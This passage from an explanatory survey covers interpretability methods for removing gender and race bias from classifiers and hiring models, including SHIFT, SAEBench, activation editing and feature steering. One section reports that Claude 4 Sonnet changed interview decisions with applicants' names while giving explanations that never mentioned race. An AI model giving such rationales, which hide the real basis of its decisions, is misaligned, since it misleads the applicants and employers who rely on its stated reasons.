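which standard software can compute for many features at once. For example, if a feature has a strength of 2 and each unit of strength lowers the loss by 0.3, deleting the feature should raise the loss by about 0.6. The slope may change on the way to zero, so Marks and colleagues average it over ten points. They then add up the estimates over the tokens in each biography, average over biographies, and keep the features with the largest effects. This left 67.

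Next, a person decides what each of those features represents. Marks and colleagues looked at the passages from a large general collection of text that activated each feature most strongly, and at the words whose probability changed most when they deleted the feature. They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to the occupation. Some of these made the language model more likely to produce words associated with women.

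SHIFT then ablates the irrelevant features. The developer can finish by training the classifier further on the original biased data, with those features still switched off.

### What the deletion achieved

The table gives accuracy on the balanced test set. The ideal for gender is 50%, the result of guessing.

| Method | Occupation (%) | Gender (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
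| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features ablated, chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Concept bottleneck probing, a text version of a CBM, predicts the occupation from how closely the model's activations match a set of concept directions. In the two rows that use gender labels, the units are those with the largest effect on gender predictions in the balanced data. The features Marks and colleagues chose themselves did just as well on average as features chosen that way, and better for the worst group. They abandoned a version of SHIFT that used ordinary neurons because they could interpret almost none of the neurons.

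The first two columns also let us calculate the classifier's accuracy on people who fit the stereotype. For a male professor or a female nurse, each prediction matches both occupation and gender or neither. For everyone else, it matches exactly one. The two accuracies therefore add up to 50% plus the accuracy on people who fit the stereotype. The unedited classifier got the occupation right for 99.3% of male professors and female nurses but only 24.5% of female professors and male nurses. After SHIFT, the figures were 92.5% and 84.5%, and retraining raised them to 95.1% and 91.1%. Some biographies are harder to classify without gender as a clue. Even the classifier trained on balanced data got only 92.4% of male professors and female nurses right, so the drop from 99.3% is not a sign of damage.

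The success of retraining is surprising because retraining brought the shortcut back on Waterbirds and ImSitu. A gender shortcut helps even more on the training data here, but the retrained classifier relied on gender slightly less. One possible reason is that SHIFT deletes features inside the language model, starting with the vectors for individual words, so later layers have less information about gender. Tong and colleagues deleted only concept scores and left the image vector behind them unchanged. Another possible reason is that a few words carry most of the information about gender in a biography.

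### Is the test too easy?

A post on the forum LessWrong, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, argues that this second reason makes Bias in Bios a poor test. Biographies contain many pronouns and titles such as "she" and "Mr", so an SAE that could only recognise particular words would be enough to remove most of the bias.

To show this, the post's author deleted only the 10 gender features from the embedding layer, where the model has looked up each token but has not yet combined it with its context. Occupation accuracy reached 85.6% and worst-group accuracy 72.3%, close to the results of deleting all 55 features. Deleting only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) had already reported a similar result, with 86% for the embedding features alone and 88% for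 features from the whole network.

As a much simpler alternative, the author deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biased training biographies and trained an ordinary classifier on the remaining text. With activations from an early layer of Pythia-70M, this classifier got 93.7% of occupations right and 89.2% in the worst group, slightly better than SHIFT with retraining. The comparison is a little unfair because SHIFT used a later layer, where deleting the words gave only 86.5%. But someone who only wants a fair occupation classifier can choose whichever layer works best, and deleting words doesn't require training any SAEs.

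In a reply, a commenter accepts the criticism but says SHIFT did work as intended, since the classifier could have relearned gender after the deletion and did not. The commenter concedes that SHIFT did not beat a simple alternative and may have worked only because it amounted to deleting gendered words. If so, it might fail wherever deleting words fails. The commenter sees only very weak evidence that SHIFT works more generally and suggests testing both methods on product reviews.

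According to the reply, SHIFT can also reveal a bias nobody has noticed, whereas someone has to know about a bias to delete the right words. This would be valuable, but the experiment is weak evidence for it, because Marks and colleagues had built the gender bias into the data and knew what to look for. A better test would resemble Yuksekgonul and colleagues' study, in which the volunteers did not know what was wrong with the models.

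A comment on another post, *Hard DBIC*, raises a separate problem. Marks and colleagues interpreted the features using general text, which probably includes many female professors and male nurses. SHIFT may therefore have had indirect help from the kind of example missing from the training set. A reply said that the biased biographies alone would probably have been enough to interpret the features, which seems likely for a feature that responds to "she".

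The objection about single words is more serious for hiring, because a CV rarely refers to the applicant as "he" or "she". SHIFT's success at deleting pronoun features is weak evidence that it could remove proxies such as a career break, or that a person reading the features would recognise those proxies as clues to gender.

### From SHIFT to a benchmark

Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into an automatic test of SAE quality called *spurious correlation removal*. The test is based on the idea that a good SAE should represent gender and occupation with separate features, so that deleting the gender features leaves the occupation intact. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) then included it in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for comparing SAEs.

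The benchmark replaces the person with a second classifier, which learns to predict gender. For each feature, it computes

(d · p) × (average strength for one gender − average strength for the other),

where d is the feature's direction and p is the direction the gender classifier uses. A feature ranks highly if it differs between men and women and also pushes the activation towards one of the gender classifier's answers. The benchmark ablates the n features with the largest values, ignoring the sign, and tests the biased occupation classifier again. This is quick and repeatable, but it uses gender labels, which SHIFT did not need.

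The score is

(accuracy after ablation − baseline) / (skyline − baseline).

The baseline is the biased classifier's accuracy before the edit, and the skyline is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the desired concept. With the numbers from SHIFT before retraining, the score would be

(88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 26.6 / 31.1 ≈ 0.86.

SHIFT therefore recovered 86% of the accuracy lost to the bias. Ablating the 55 neurons would score 13.6 / 31.1, or about 0.44. A deletion that lowered accuracy would get a negative score.

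SAEBench averages results over four pairs of occupations, such as surgeons and psychologists, and four pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews. For the reviews, the spurious attribute is whether the reviewer liked the product.

Despite its name, the test doesn't always measure bias removal. In their 2024 experiments, Karvonen and colleagues found that classifiers built on Pythia-70M relied mostly on gender, but those built on the larger Gemma-2-2B relied mostly on occupation. With some training settings, the Gemma classifier was less than 55% accurate on gender, so there was hardly any bias to remove. They changed the settings to make it use both signals, then deleted *occupation* features to see whether its gender predictions improved. For professors and nurses, the best SAE raised gender accuracy from 64% to 83% and lowered occupation accuracy from 86% to 65%. This tests whether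 an SAE separates the two concepts, though nobody would want that edit in practice.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together in nested groups, scored highest on Gemma-2-2B in the 2025 comparison. Karvonen and colleagues report that such designs beat the alternatives by 30–40% on this test and one other. The advantage disappeared on the smaller Pythia-160M.

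Most other designs scored worse as the number of features grew from about 4,000 to 65,000. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a larger SAE splits a broad concept into many narrow ones. If "female" becomes separate features for "she", "mother" and women's first names, deleting a fixed number of features removes less of the concept. This score can also fall while other measures of SAE quality improve. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) found that a short round of extra training made single features better at detecting concepts but notably lowered the spurious correlation removal score.

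In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) tried to improve SAE features by linking the direction the SAE uses to detect each feature with the one it uses to rebuild the activation. This raised the score on Pythia-160M at every level of sparsity, but on Gemma-2-2B it helped only when more than about 110 features were active at a time.

Small differences on this benchmark may not be reliable, though. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the test five times on one of Google DeepMind's public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed. The average score was 0.174 with 10 features ablated and 0.351 with 500. For a classifier with the same baseline and skyline as in the SHIFT experiment, those scores would mean gains of only about 5 and 11 percentage points. Chanin calculates that two SAEs tested once each would have to differ by at least 0.031 with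 10 features, or 0.086 with 500, for the difference to be reliable.

Chanin, who co-wrote SAEBench, found more basic problems. With 500 features ablated, scores fell as SAEs trained for longer, as though training made them worse. With 10 ablated, this happened to two of the four SAEs in one comparison. Chanin also built artificial activations from a known list of features to check how well each SAE recovered them. The rank correlation between an SAE's score and how well it recovered the features was 0.65 with 10 features ablated but −0.64 with 500, meaning that better SAEs tended to score lower when 500 were ablated.

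Even when the benchmark deleted 10 features, an SAE that Chanin constructed to be perfect scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, possibly because a perfect SAE needs only one feature for the spurious attribute and the other nine deleted features may be useful. Chanin recommends not using the benchmark at all. This recommendation is about ranking SAEs, and the accuracy gains in the original SHIFT experiment don't depend on the benchmark.

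### When a gender feature contains more than gender

A concept split across many features is hard to delete completely. One feature can also contain several concepts, so that deleting it removes too much. This does not always seem to be a problem in text. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, ablated SAE features in Gemma-2-9B and reduced its race and gender stereotypes about professions without making it worse at recognising demographic groups from names. Choosing the features with the largest estimated effect on the output worked best for stereotypes about professions, while choosing those that correlated with the demographic attribute worked better for stereotypes about education.

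Results were worse on images. In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) tried to remove gender from CLIP's image vectors while keeping hair colour. They trained an SAE with 16,384 features and selected the 16 whose strengths differed most between pictures of men and women in CelebA. They measured bias by retrieving 500 pictures at a time with text queries and comparing the mix of men and women with the mix in the whole dataset. A gender skew of zero means the two match. They also measured how well the vectors distinguish hair colours in the group where they do worst, with a score of 0.5 being chance.

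| Edit to the 16 features | Gender skew | Hair colour, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| Ablated | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| Directions removed | 0.035 | 0.629 |
| Directions combined, then removed | 0.079 | 0.752 |

Ablation roughly halved the gender skew but left hair colour classification barely better than chance for the worst group. When Bărbălau and colleagues instead chose the 16 features with a linear gender classifier, ablation more than doubled the skew, to 0.260.

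They suggest that the SAE's gender features represent something like "human and male" and "human and female", rather than purely "male" or "female". These features also include hair and eyes, so deleting them also deletes information about people in general.

Their method, Select-and-Project, cancels out the shared part by giving the features opposite signs. It trains a classifier to predict gender from the 16 features and uses the classifier's weights w to combine the directions u with which the SAE detects them:

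v = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w₁₆u₁₆.

It then removes the part of the image vector x that lies along v:

x′ = x − ((x · v) / (v · v)) v.

Suppose an image vector has just two numbers, the first for human traits such as hair and the second for gender. The "human and male" direction is (1, 1) and the "human and female" direction is (1, −1). With weights of 1 and −1, the combined direction is

v = (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2),

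which contains only gender. Removing it from a picture with the vector (3, 1) leaves (3, 0), so the hair information survives. Removing both original directions would leave (0, 0).

Combining the directions this way restored the worst-group hair score to 0.752, almost exactly its original value. It also removed less of the bias, leaving a skew of 0.079, compared with 0.035 when the directions were not combined. Some of the recovery may therefore come from making a smaller edit. The combined version removes one direction, while the other apparently removes all 16, and removing fewer directions would protect hair colour to some extent even if the features were pure. Bărbălau and colleagues offer the "human and male" account as an intuition and do not directly test what the features contain.

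Removing a single direction was not enough by itself. When they trained a gender classifier on the whole image vector and removed the direction it used, the hair score stayed at 0.754 but the skew rose to 0.146, worse than with no edit. They argue that limiting the classifier to 16 features stops it from using other things that happen to correlate with gender in the pictures. If so, the SAE is useful mainly for narrowing down where to look for gender, even though its features are too mixed to delete. The method also needs an attribute with two values, because it subtracts one from the other, so it cannot yet handle race.

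## Neutralising race and gender inside language models that screen job applicants

SHIFT removed gender from an occupation classifier largely by deleting features for words such as "she", which rarely appear in a résumé. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested a more practical task, in which a language model reads a résumé and decides whether to interview the applicant. They found one direction for race and one for gender in the model's activations, without using an SAE, and moved every activation to a neutral point along both. The average gaps in interview rates between racial and gender groups nearly disappeared, even when a college affiliation was the only clue to the applicant's race.

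### Bias that simple tests miss

Karvonen and Marks used 111 real résumés from people in information technology. They gave each résumé names and pronouns that suggested a Black or white man or woman and left the rest unchanged, so a consistent difference in interview rates had to come from the name or pronouns. Every prompt also included one of four instructions against discrimination. One of these explicitly ruled out both favouring and penalising historically disadvantaged groups.

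The instructions seemed to work when the prompts included little information about the job. In four open-weight (publicly downloadable) models, the average racial gap was at most about 2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added the company's name, the job's location and text from Meta's careers page. The gap rose to nearly 12 points in Mistral Small 24B and to between 6 and 9 points in Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o. The models favoured Black candidates over white candidates and women over men, though the gender gap was usually smaller.

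The gaps in the three commercial models stayed about the same when Karvonen and Marks deleted the language about diversity from Meta's page, which had seemed a likely cause. Text from General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps in the same direction.

Asking the models for a short explanation before the answer reduced the racial gap in some cases. It fell from about 7 points to 4 in GPT-4o, and from about 8 to zero in Gemini. When the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of applicants, the gap rose to about 5 points in GPT-4o and 7 in Gemini. An employer who tested one prompt and found no bias could introduce it by adding a sentence about how selective the company is.

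The explanations didn't reveal the bias either. Karvonen and Marks searched them for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found no mention of race or gender as a reason. They also looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the name. In one case, it accepted "Tamika Williams", and the stated reason was that her engineering degree and 20 years of experience outweighed a career spent in the military. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, and one stated reason was that military career. Each explanation looks reasonable by itself, so you can see the problem only by comparing the two decisions.

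### Moving activations to the midpoint

The edit, *affine concept editing*, needs examples of each group to find the directions. Karvonen and Marks took these from an existing set of invented scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending, not from the résumés they used for testing. For each layer, they averaged the activations over all tokens in the examples about one group to get r₊, and did the same for the other group to get r₋. They then computed

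d = (r₊ − r₋) / (σ + 0.0001),

where σ holds the standard deviation of each number in the activation, and the division is number by number. Dividing d by its length gives the direction u. The neutral value is halfway between the two groups' averages along u:

b = ½(⟨r₊, u⟩ + ⟨r₋, u⟩).

While the model reads a résumé, the edit changes each activation v to

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u.

The new activation's component along u is always b, regardless of its original value. This is the same reset as in the bird example, applied at every layer and every token. If it skipped some tokens, the model could still infer race from the name and copy that information to the position where it makes the decision.

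Suppose an activation has just two numbers, and the averages for the two groups are (13, 14) and (7, 6). If both numbers vary by the same amount, u is (0.6, 0.8). The groups average 19 and 9 along this direction, so b = 14. Now take two applicants with the same qualifications but different names:

| | Activation | Position along u | Moved to the midpoint | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | (12, 11) | 16 | (10.8, 9.4) | (2.4, −1.8) |
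| Applicant B | (9, 7) | 11 | (10.8, 9.4) | (2.4, −1.8) |

Both edits make the applicants identical, but moving them to the midpoint shifts them by only 2 and 3 units. Setting the component to zero shifts them by 16 and 11 and leaves an activation unlike either group's. Most of the 14 units at the midpoint are unrelated to race, because both groups have a large positive value on this component. Later layers were trained on activations that include this shared part, and zeroing removes it along with the difference between the groups.

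In early tests, Karvonen and Marks found that zeroing worked in Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. They suggest that Gemma-3's unusually large activations may explain why.

Dividing by σ also reduced the damage to Gemma-3, probably because it stops the noisiest numbers from dominating the direction. But it can leave part of the difference between groups in place. Suppose the groups differ by 2 in both numbers, but the first has a standard deviation of 1 and the second of 10. Then d is about (2, 0.2), so the edit acts almost entirely on the first number, and most of the difference in the second remains. That difference only weakly indicates the group because the second number varies so much, but a later layer could still use it. Removing every linear trace of an attribute requires a different calculation, called linear erasure.

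Editing race and gender together introduces another small imprecision, because Karvonen and Marks compute both corrections from the original activation and subtract them at the same time. If the two directions overlap, each correction slightly disturbs the other, and the result is only approximately neutral.

### What the edit achieved

The table shows racial gaps in percentage points, averaged over the four anti-bias instructions. Positive numbers favour Black candidates over white ones. In the "college" columns, the résumés had no names and signalled race only through membership of a college's alumni network. Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, indicated a Black candidate, while Georgetown and Emory indicated a white one. The last column is the change in accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

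| Model | Simple test | Meta details | Meta details, edited | College | College, edited | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | 7.6 | −1.0 | −0.10 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 2.3 | 0.3 | −0.48 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.0 | −1.11 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 7.6 | −2.1 | −3.71 |

The edit also worked with General Motors' details and the "top 10%" rule, cutting racial gaps of 2.5 to 5.8 points to 0.6 or less. Karvonen and Marks report that the remaining gaps were typically under 1 point and always under 2.5. The largest was a gender gap of 2.4 points in Mistral, down from 6.8.

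The college result is the most encouraging because the edit removed the gap using race directions from a dataset that didn't signal race through colleges. This suggests that the models were inferring race from the college and acting on it, rather than mainly responding to the wealth or prestige that a college can also suggest. A career break could be a proxy for gender in the same way, and the edit might neutralise that proxy without anyone having to list it. The model could still use the career break for other reasons.

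Karvonen and Marks don't retrain the model after the edit, so it can't learn a new way to infer race, as the action recogniser seems to have done with gender. But the model may already have another way to infer race that the edit doesn't remove.

An employer would use only one prompt, but these results are averages over four, and the gaps varied between prompts. After the edit, Gemma-3 12B's average gender gap with Meta's details was 0.7 points in favour of women. With one of the anti-bias instructions, the gap was 5.4 points in favour of women, and with another it was 3.2 points in favour of men. Some of this variation is probably chance, because each rate is based on only 222 decisions, so a gap of 5.4 points is a difference of 12 interviews.

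### Equal rates, but for whom?

Setting activations to the midpoint between two groups doesn't necessarily produce an interview rate halfway between theirs. With Meta's details, Mistral originally interviewed 45.5% of Black candidates and 33.9% of white ones. After the edit, the rates were 32.7% and 33.2%, so nearly all the change came from interviewing fewer Black candidates. Gemma-3 12B's rates rose from 58.6% for Black candidates and 48.3% for white ones to about 67% for both. Karvonen and Marks say that changes in the overall rate mainly reflect the correction of bias, but Gemma's new rate is well above even the favoured group's original rate, so the edit apparently also made the model more lenient.

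Equal interview rates also don't show that the model picked the best candidates, since a model that chose at random would have equal rates too. The résumés carry no label for who would do the job well, so Karvonen and Marks couldn't measure accuracy or equalised odds. MMLU tests knowledge, not the ability to judge a résumé. The overall interview rate in the simple test changed by at most 1.8 points, which is reassuring, but the model could still have selected different people.

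Another limit is that the edit requires changing activations while the model runs, so Karvonen and Marks could apply it only to the open-weight models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could do the same to their own models, but an employer who pays to use one cannot.

The method also treats race as Black or white and gender as male or female. With more groups there is no single midpoint, and one direction may not capture all the differences. Karvonen and Marks suggest neutralising several directions together (a *subspace*) instead. Two other researchers had already tried that with four racial groups, and it worked less well.

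### Race subspaces that did not always transfer

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, studied two smaller models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B. They invented short profiles of university and job applicants whose first names suggested they were Asian, Black, Latino or white. Gemma admitted 62% of white applicants and 50% of Black ones. LLaMA hired 83% of Asian applicants and 50% of white ones. Telling the models not to discriminate often made them accept or reject nearly everyone, and in some cases more than doubled Gemma's bias.

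To find race inside the models, Nguyen and Tan used *distributed alignment search*, which looks for the part of an activation that has the same effect on the decision as the applicant's name. Take a target applicant t and a source applicant s. At the last token of the prompt, the method replaces t's activation H(t) with

H′ = P⊥H(t) + PH(s),

where P keeps the part of an activation inside a candidate subspace and P⊥ keeps the rest. Training adjusts the subspace until the model's decision matches the one it would make for someone with t's qualifications and s's name. For Gemma, the best subspaces achieved this about 85% of the time. They were large, with 500 of the activation's 2,048 dimensions.

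Nguyen and Tan then replaced the part inside the subspace with its average over all four races. To measure bias, they kept the qualifications the same, varied the race, and computed the standard deviation of the four yes-or-no decisions. They averaged this over all profiles and multiplied by 100, which gives a score from 0 to 50. The table shows the results for Gemma when they found the subspace in one setting and used it in the same setting or another.

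| Subspace from | Used on | Bias before | Bias after | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | Admissions | 13.5 | 5.8 | +5.0 |
| Hiring | Hiring | 8.6 | 5.3 | +2.3 |
| Admissions | Hiring | 7.3 | 2.7 | +4.3 |
| Hiring | Admissions | 11.9 | 8.3 | +0.4 |
| Profile in prose | Profile as a list | 9.5 | 3.1 | −37.2 |
| Profile as a list | Profile in prose | 10.9 | 6.4 | +2.1 |
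| Race implied by name | Race stated | 22.3 | 4.8 | +20.5 |
| Race stated | Race implied by name | 12.0 | 4.4 | +12.4 |

The race subspace found in admissions decisions also reduced bias in hiring decisions, but it failed when the same admissions profile appeared as a bulleted list. Gemma then rejected about 96% of applicants, which lowers the bias score only because nearly everyone gets the same answer. When the profile stated the applicant's race, replacing the entire activation with an average reduced bias about as much as editing only the race subspace, so targeting the subspace added little.

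Averaging worked less well on LLaMA. Even in the hiring task used to find the subspace, it raised the bias score from 26.8 to 37.8 and reversed the racial preference, so that LLaMA hired 85% of white applicants and 20% of Asian applicants. When the subspace came from the admissions task instead, LLaMA hired every applicant.

### Why one edit transferred better

Nguyen and Tan conclude that models may represent race differently when the task changes even slightly. Karvonen and Marks knew of this result and took their directions from a different dataset to test whether those directions would transfer. Neither paper tried the other's method on its own task, so the reason for the difference is uncertain, though several are plausible.

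The size of the subspace probably matters. One direction out of thousands is unlikely to contain much besides race, but a quarter of all dimensions almost certainly contains other things, such as how qualified the applicant is or which answer format the prompt asks for. Averaging those away could easily make a model reject everyone. In the hiring task, deleting Gemma's race subspace made the model reject every applicant, and so did deleting a random subspace of the same size.

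The edits also act in different places. Nguyen and Tan change only the last token's activations at one layer, where the model is about to answer. Their training rewards any subspace that changes the answer correctly, so the subspace it finds may encode part of the decision, in a form specific to that prompt. Karvonen and Marks compare average activations over all tokens, without using any decision, which should give a direction closer to how the model represents race when it reads the text.

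Karvonen and Marks also used more varied examples. They averaged over many kinds of scenario, so anything specific to one wording would tend to cancel out, while Nguyen and Tan trained each subspace on a single template with different details filled in. Nguyen and Tan's models were also much smaller and may represent race less consistently.

Finally, the two papers measure success differently. Karvonen and Marks use the gap in average rates, which can be zero even if changing the name changes many decisions, as long as the changes favour each group equally often. Nguyen and Tan's score counts every such change. A profile scores 0 if all four races get the same decision, 43 if one differs and 50 if they split evenly. Gemma's average score of 13.5 on admissions therefore means that race affected the decision for about 27–31% of profiles. After the edit, the score was 5.8, or about 12–13% of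 profiles. Karvonen and Marks's edit might look less complete by this measure.

### Do newer models still have these gaps?

Audits from 2026 suggest that gaps remain common but are often small. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested each of 14 models on 24,024 pairs of profiles with Black and white names. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 points. None of the later models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Most also favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender.

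That is good news, but the prompt gave only basic facts about the job, as did the simple test in which Karvonen and Marks's models had also seemed fair. The average also doesn't show how often the name changed the decision. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers to the two names in 1,775 pairs, or 7.4%, favouring the white name in 871 and the Black name in 904. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers in only 5.8% of pairs. The newer model did not consistently favour either race, but its decisions depended on the name more often, so an applicant could still lose an interview because of a name.

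Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, found larger effects when they stated each applicant's demographics outright and made models choose between two people. They tested 29 models, including GPT-5, on 177 occupations. After accounting for qualifications, they found that models trained to follow instructions selected women 13% more often than men, Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. Models without that training showed much weaker preferences.

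This helps explain why the gaps Karvonen and Marks found all pointed the same way. Wang and colleagues also traced how changing a demographic label affected the choice at each layer of one open-weight model. In the final layer, the extra training had shifted the effect of "female" and "Black" towards being hired and the effect of "disabled" away from it. Neutralising race and gender would not reduce the disability penalty unless someone also neutralised a direction for disability.

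However, the way a test asks for an answer can itself create a gap. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) found that models forced to choose between two résumés mostly picked whichever came first. When they had to choose between an Anglo candidate and one from another group, the other groups appeared to be selected at only 39% of the Anglo rate. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94% of the time. Wang and colleagues avoid the order problem by randomising the order, but their models couldn't declare a tie, so a slight preference could decide many close comparisons. That may exaggerate the bias in an ordinary screening system, but it is realistic for an employer with one vacancy.

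The direction of the bias also varies with the task. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) asked five older models to estimate salaries, and their estimates were 1.0% to 2.8% higher for men than for women with the same work history. Part of the difference came from wording the study had added to match stereotypes, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) tested six small open-weight models and found that job advertisements full of words like "competitive" lowered the scores of female candidates, while phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered those of non-white candidates.

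This variation favours a reset over steering. Adding a fixed amount of "male" to correct a preference for women could increase the bias in a task where the model already prefers men. A reset moves every applicant to the same point, which doesn't require knowing which group the model favours. Karvonen and Marks didn't test this advantage because they only saw gaps in one direction.

Even a model that treats groups equally in its answers may not do so internally. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found demographic differences along internal directions that represent expertise and influence hiring decisions, even where the decisions showed none directly. Karvonen and Marks saw a hint of the same thing when models with more race and gender features affecting their answers in the simple test seemed to become more biased in realistic tests. They had too few models to be confident,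 and couldn't reliably predict which anti-bias instructions would fail.

### What removing names achieves

Employers can remove names from résumés without access to a model's activations. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested this with 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format and five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a ten-point scale, the models scored women 0.16 points higher on average than men with the same résumé. Instructing the models to ignore names and gender did not significantly change this gap, but replacing the name with a placeholder removed nearly all of it.

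Deleting the names necessarily removed the gap between the models' evaluations of the two versions of each résumé, because only the name differed. This shows that the models were reacting to names, but not that an anonymous résumé hides an applicant's gender. GPT-4o also refused to evaluate 42% of the résumés with placeholders instead of names.

Real résumés contain clues to race and gender besides names. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of different groups. The 18 models they tested could identify ethnicity and gender almost perfectly, inferring ethnicity from languages and gender from hobbies and activities. Overall, the models favoured résumés containing details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men, which again differs from the usual pattern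 with names.

Chen and Xiao show that also deleting the list of languages isn't enough. They gave all 620 résumés the same language entry and varied only the description of community work and interests. Models still identified the intended background 76% of the time. The models were always right when the clues were explicit, but with subtle clues their success ranged from 9% to 69%, depending on the model. Rewriting résumés may not solve the problem either. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found that gender could still be inferred from German résumés written by language models, even after anonymisation and gender-neutral rewriting.

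A model that can guess an applicant's background won't necessarily use it to judge them. When Chen and Xiao asked for a suitability score out of 100, any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points. Tan and colleagues found larger disparities with other groups, clues and models. The ability to infer ethnicity is therefore a warning sign of discrimination, not proof of it.

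Deleting names is still a sensible first step, since it is easy and works with any model. The reason to edit activations is that other clues to race and gender remain after the names are gone. Karvonen and Marks's test with colleges is promising, but those colleges are strong and familiar signals of race. Hobbies and volunteering would be a harder test, particularly if they affect the model's decision directly rather than through an inference about race or gender.

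## Turning social-bias features up and down in Claude 3 Sonnet

Karvonen and Marks moved every applicant to the same neutral point. Steering is more flexible, because a developer can choose how far to turn a concept up or down. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early large test of steering against social bias. It used sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in Claude 3 Sonnet, the language model in which Templeton and colleagues had found the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Two features reduced many biases at once, but others changed biases that seemed unrelated to them.

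### Twenty-nine features and a range of strengths

The researchers chose 29 features, out of about 34 million, with labels such as gender roles, ageism, racism, political ideology and impartiality. They steered the model by adding a multiple of a feature's direction throughout the prompt, and varied this multiple, the *steering factor*, from −20 to 20.

The researchers measured stereotypes with BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers nine kinds of social bias. A typical question describes two people from different groups and asks, for example, which of them is bad with computers. If the text doesn't reveal the answer, the right choice is "can't tell". For these ambiguous questions, the usual bias score is the share of stereotyped answers minus the share that go against the stereotype. A model that answers 100 questions with 80 "can't tells", 15 stereotyped answers and 5 opposite ones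 scores 10%. Other BBQ questions contain the answer, so a model that always chooses "can't tell" gets those wrong.

To check whether steering harmed the model's capabilities, the researchers tested it on MMLU, which covers general knowledge, and PubMedQA, which asks about biomedical research. Accuracy held up reasonably well for steering factors between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. To their surprise, the range was much the same for all 29 features.

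Multiple-choice accuracy doesn't capture every way steering changes the model's text. *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) gives the model's completions of "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, the model offered six endings, five with a female nurse and one with a male nurse. With the "Gender bias awareness" feature at 5, it gave one ending, with a female nurse, and added that nursing has historically been a female profession but that many nurses are men. At 12, it discussed the shortage of men in primary teaching instead of the nurse.

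### Effects on bias and political opinions

The table lists some of the main results. Anthropic gives the changes as percentages, but they are probably percentage points, since it describes a fall from 25% to nearly zero as a decrease of 25%.

| Feature | Steering factor | What changed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | −5 to 5 | Gender bias | +10 |
| Gender bias awareness | −5 to 5 | Age bias | +13 |
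| Multiple perspectives and balance | 0 to 5 | Overall bias | about −3 |
| Multiple perspectives and balance | 0 to 5 | Age bias | −17 |
| Multiple perspectives and balance | 0 to 5 | Disability bias | −7 |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | −5 to 5 | Anti-abortion answers | +50 |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | −5 to 5 | Anti-immigration answers | +22 |
| Immigrants taking jobs | −5 to 5 | Anti-immigration answers | +4 |

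Turning "Gender bias awareness" up increased gender bias, although a developer might well do so to reduce it. Turning the feature down would have worked better on this measure. The effect on age bias was even larger, although the feature doesn't particularly respond to text about age. Anthropic calls such changes *off-target effects*.

"Multiple perspectives and balance" and a similar feature, "Neutrality and impartiality", tended to lower bias in all nine BBQ categories. This may be partly because they made the model answer "can't tell" more often, which lowers the score even if its other answers are just as stereotyped. That would also explain why "Neutrality and impartiality" slightly reduced accuracy on BBQ. "Multiple perspectives and balance" didn't reduce accuracy, so it looks like the better edit. But its overall effect was small, and Anthropic sampled only ten answers per question,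 which makes small effects hard to detect.

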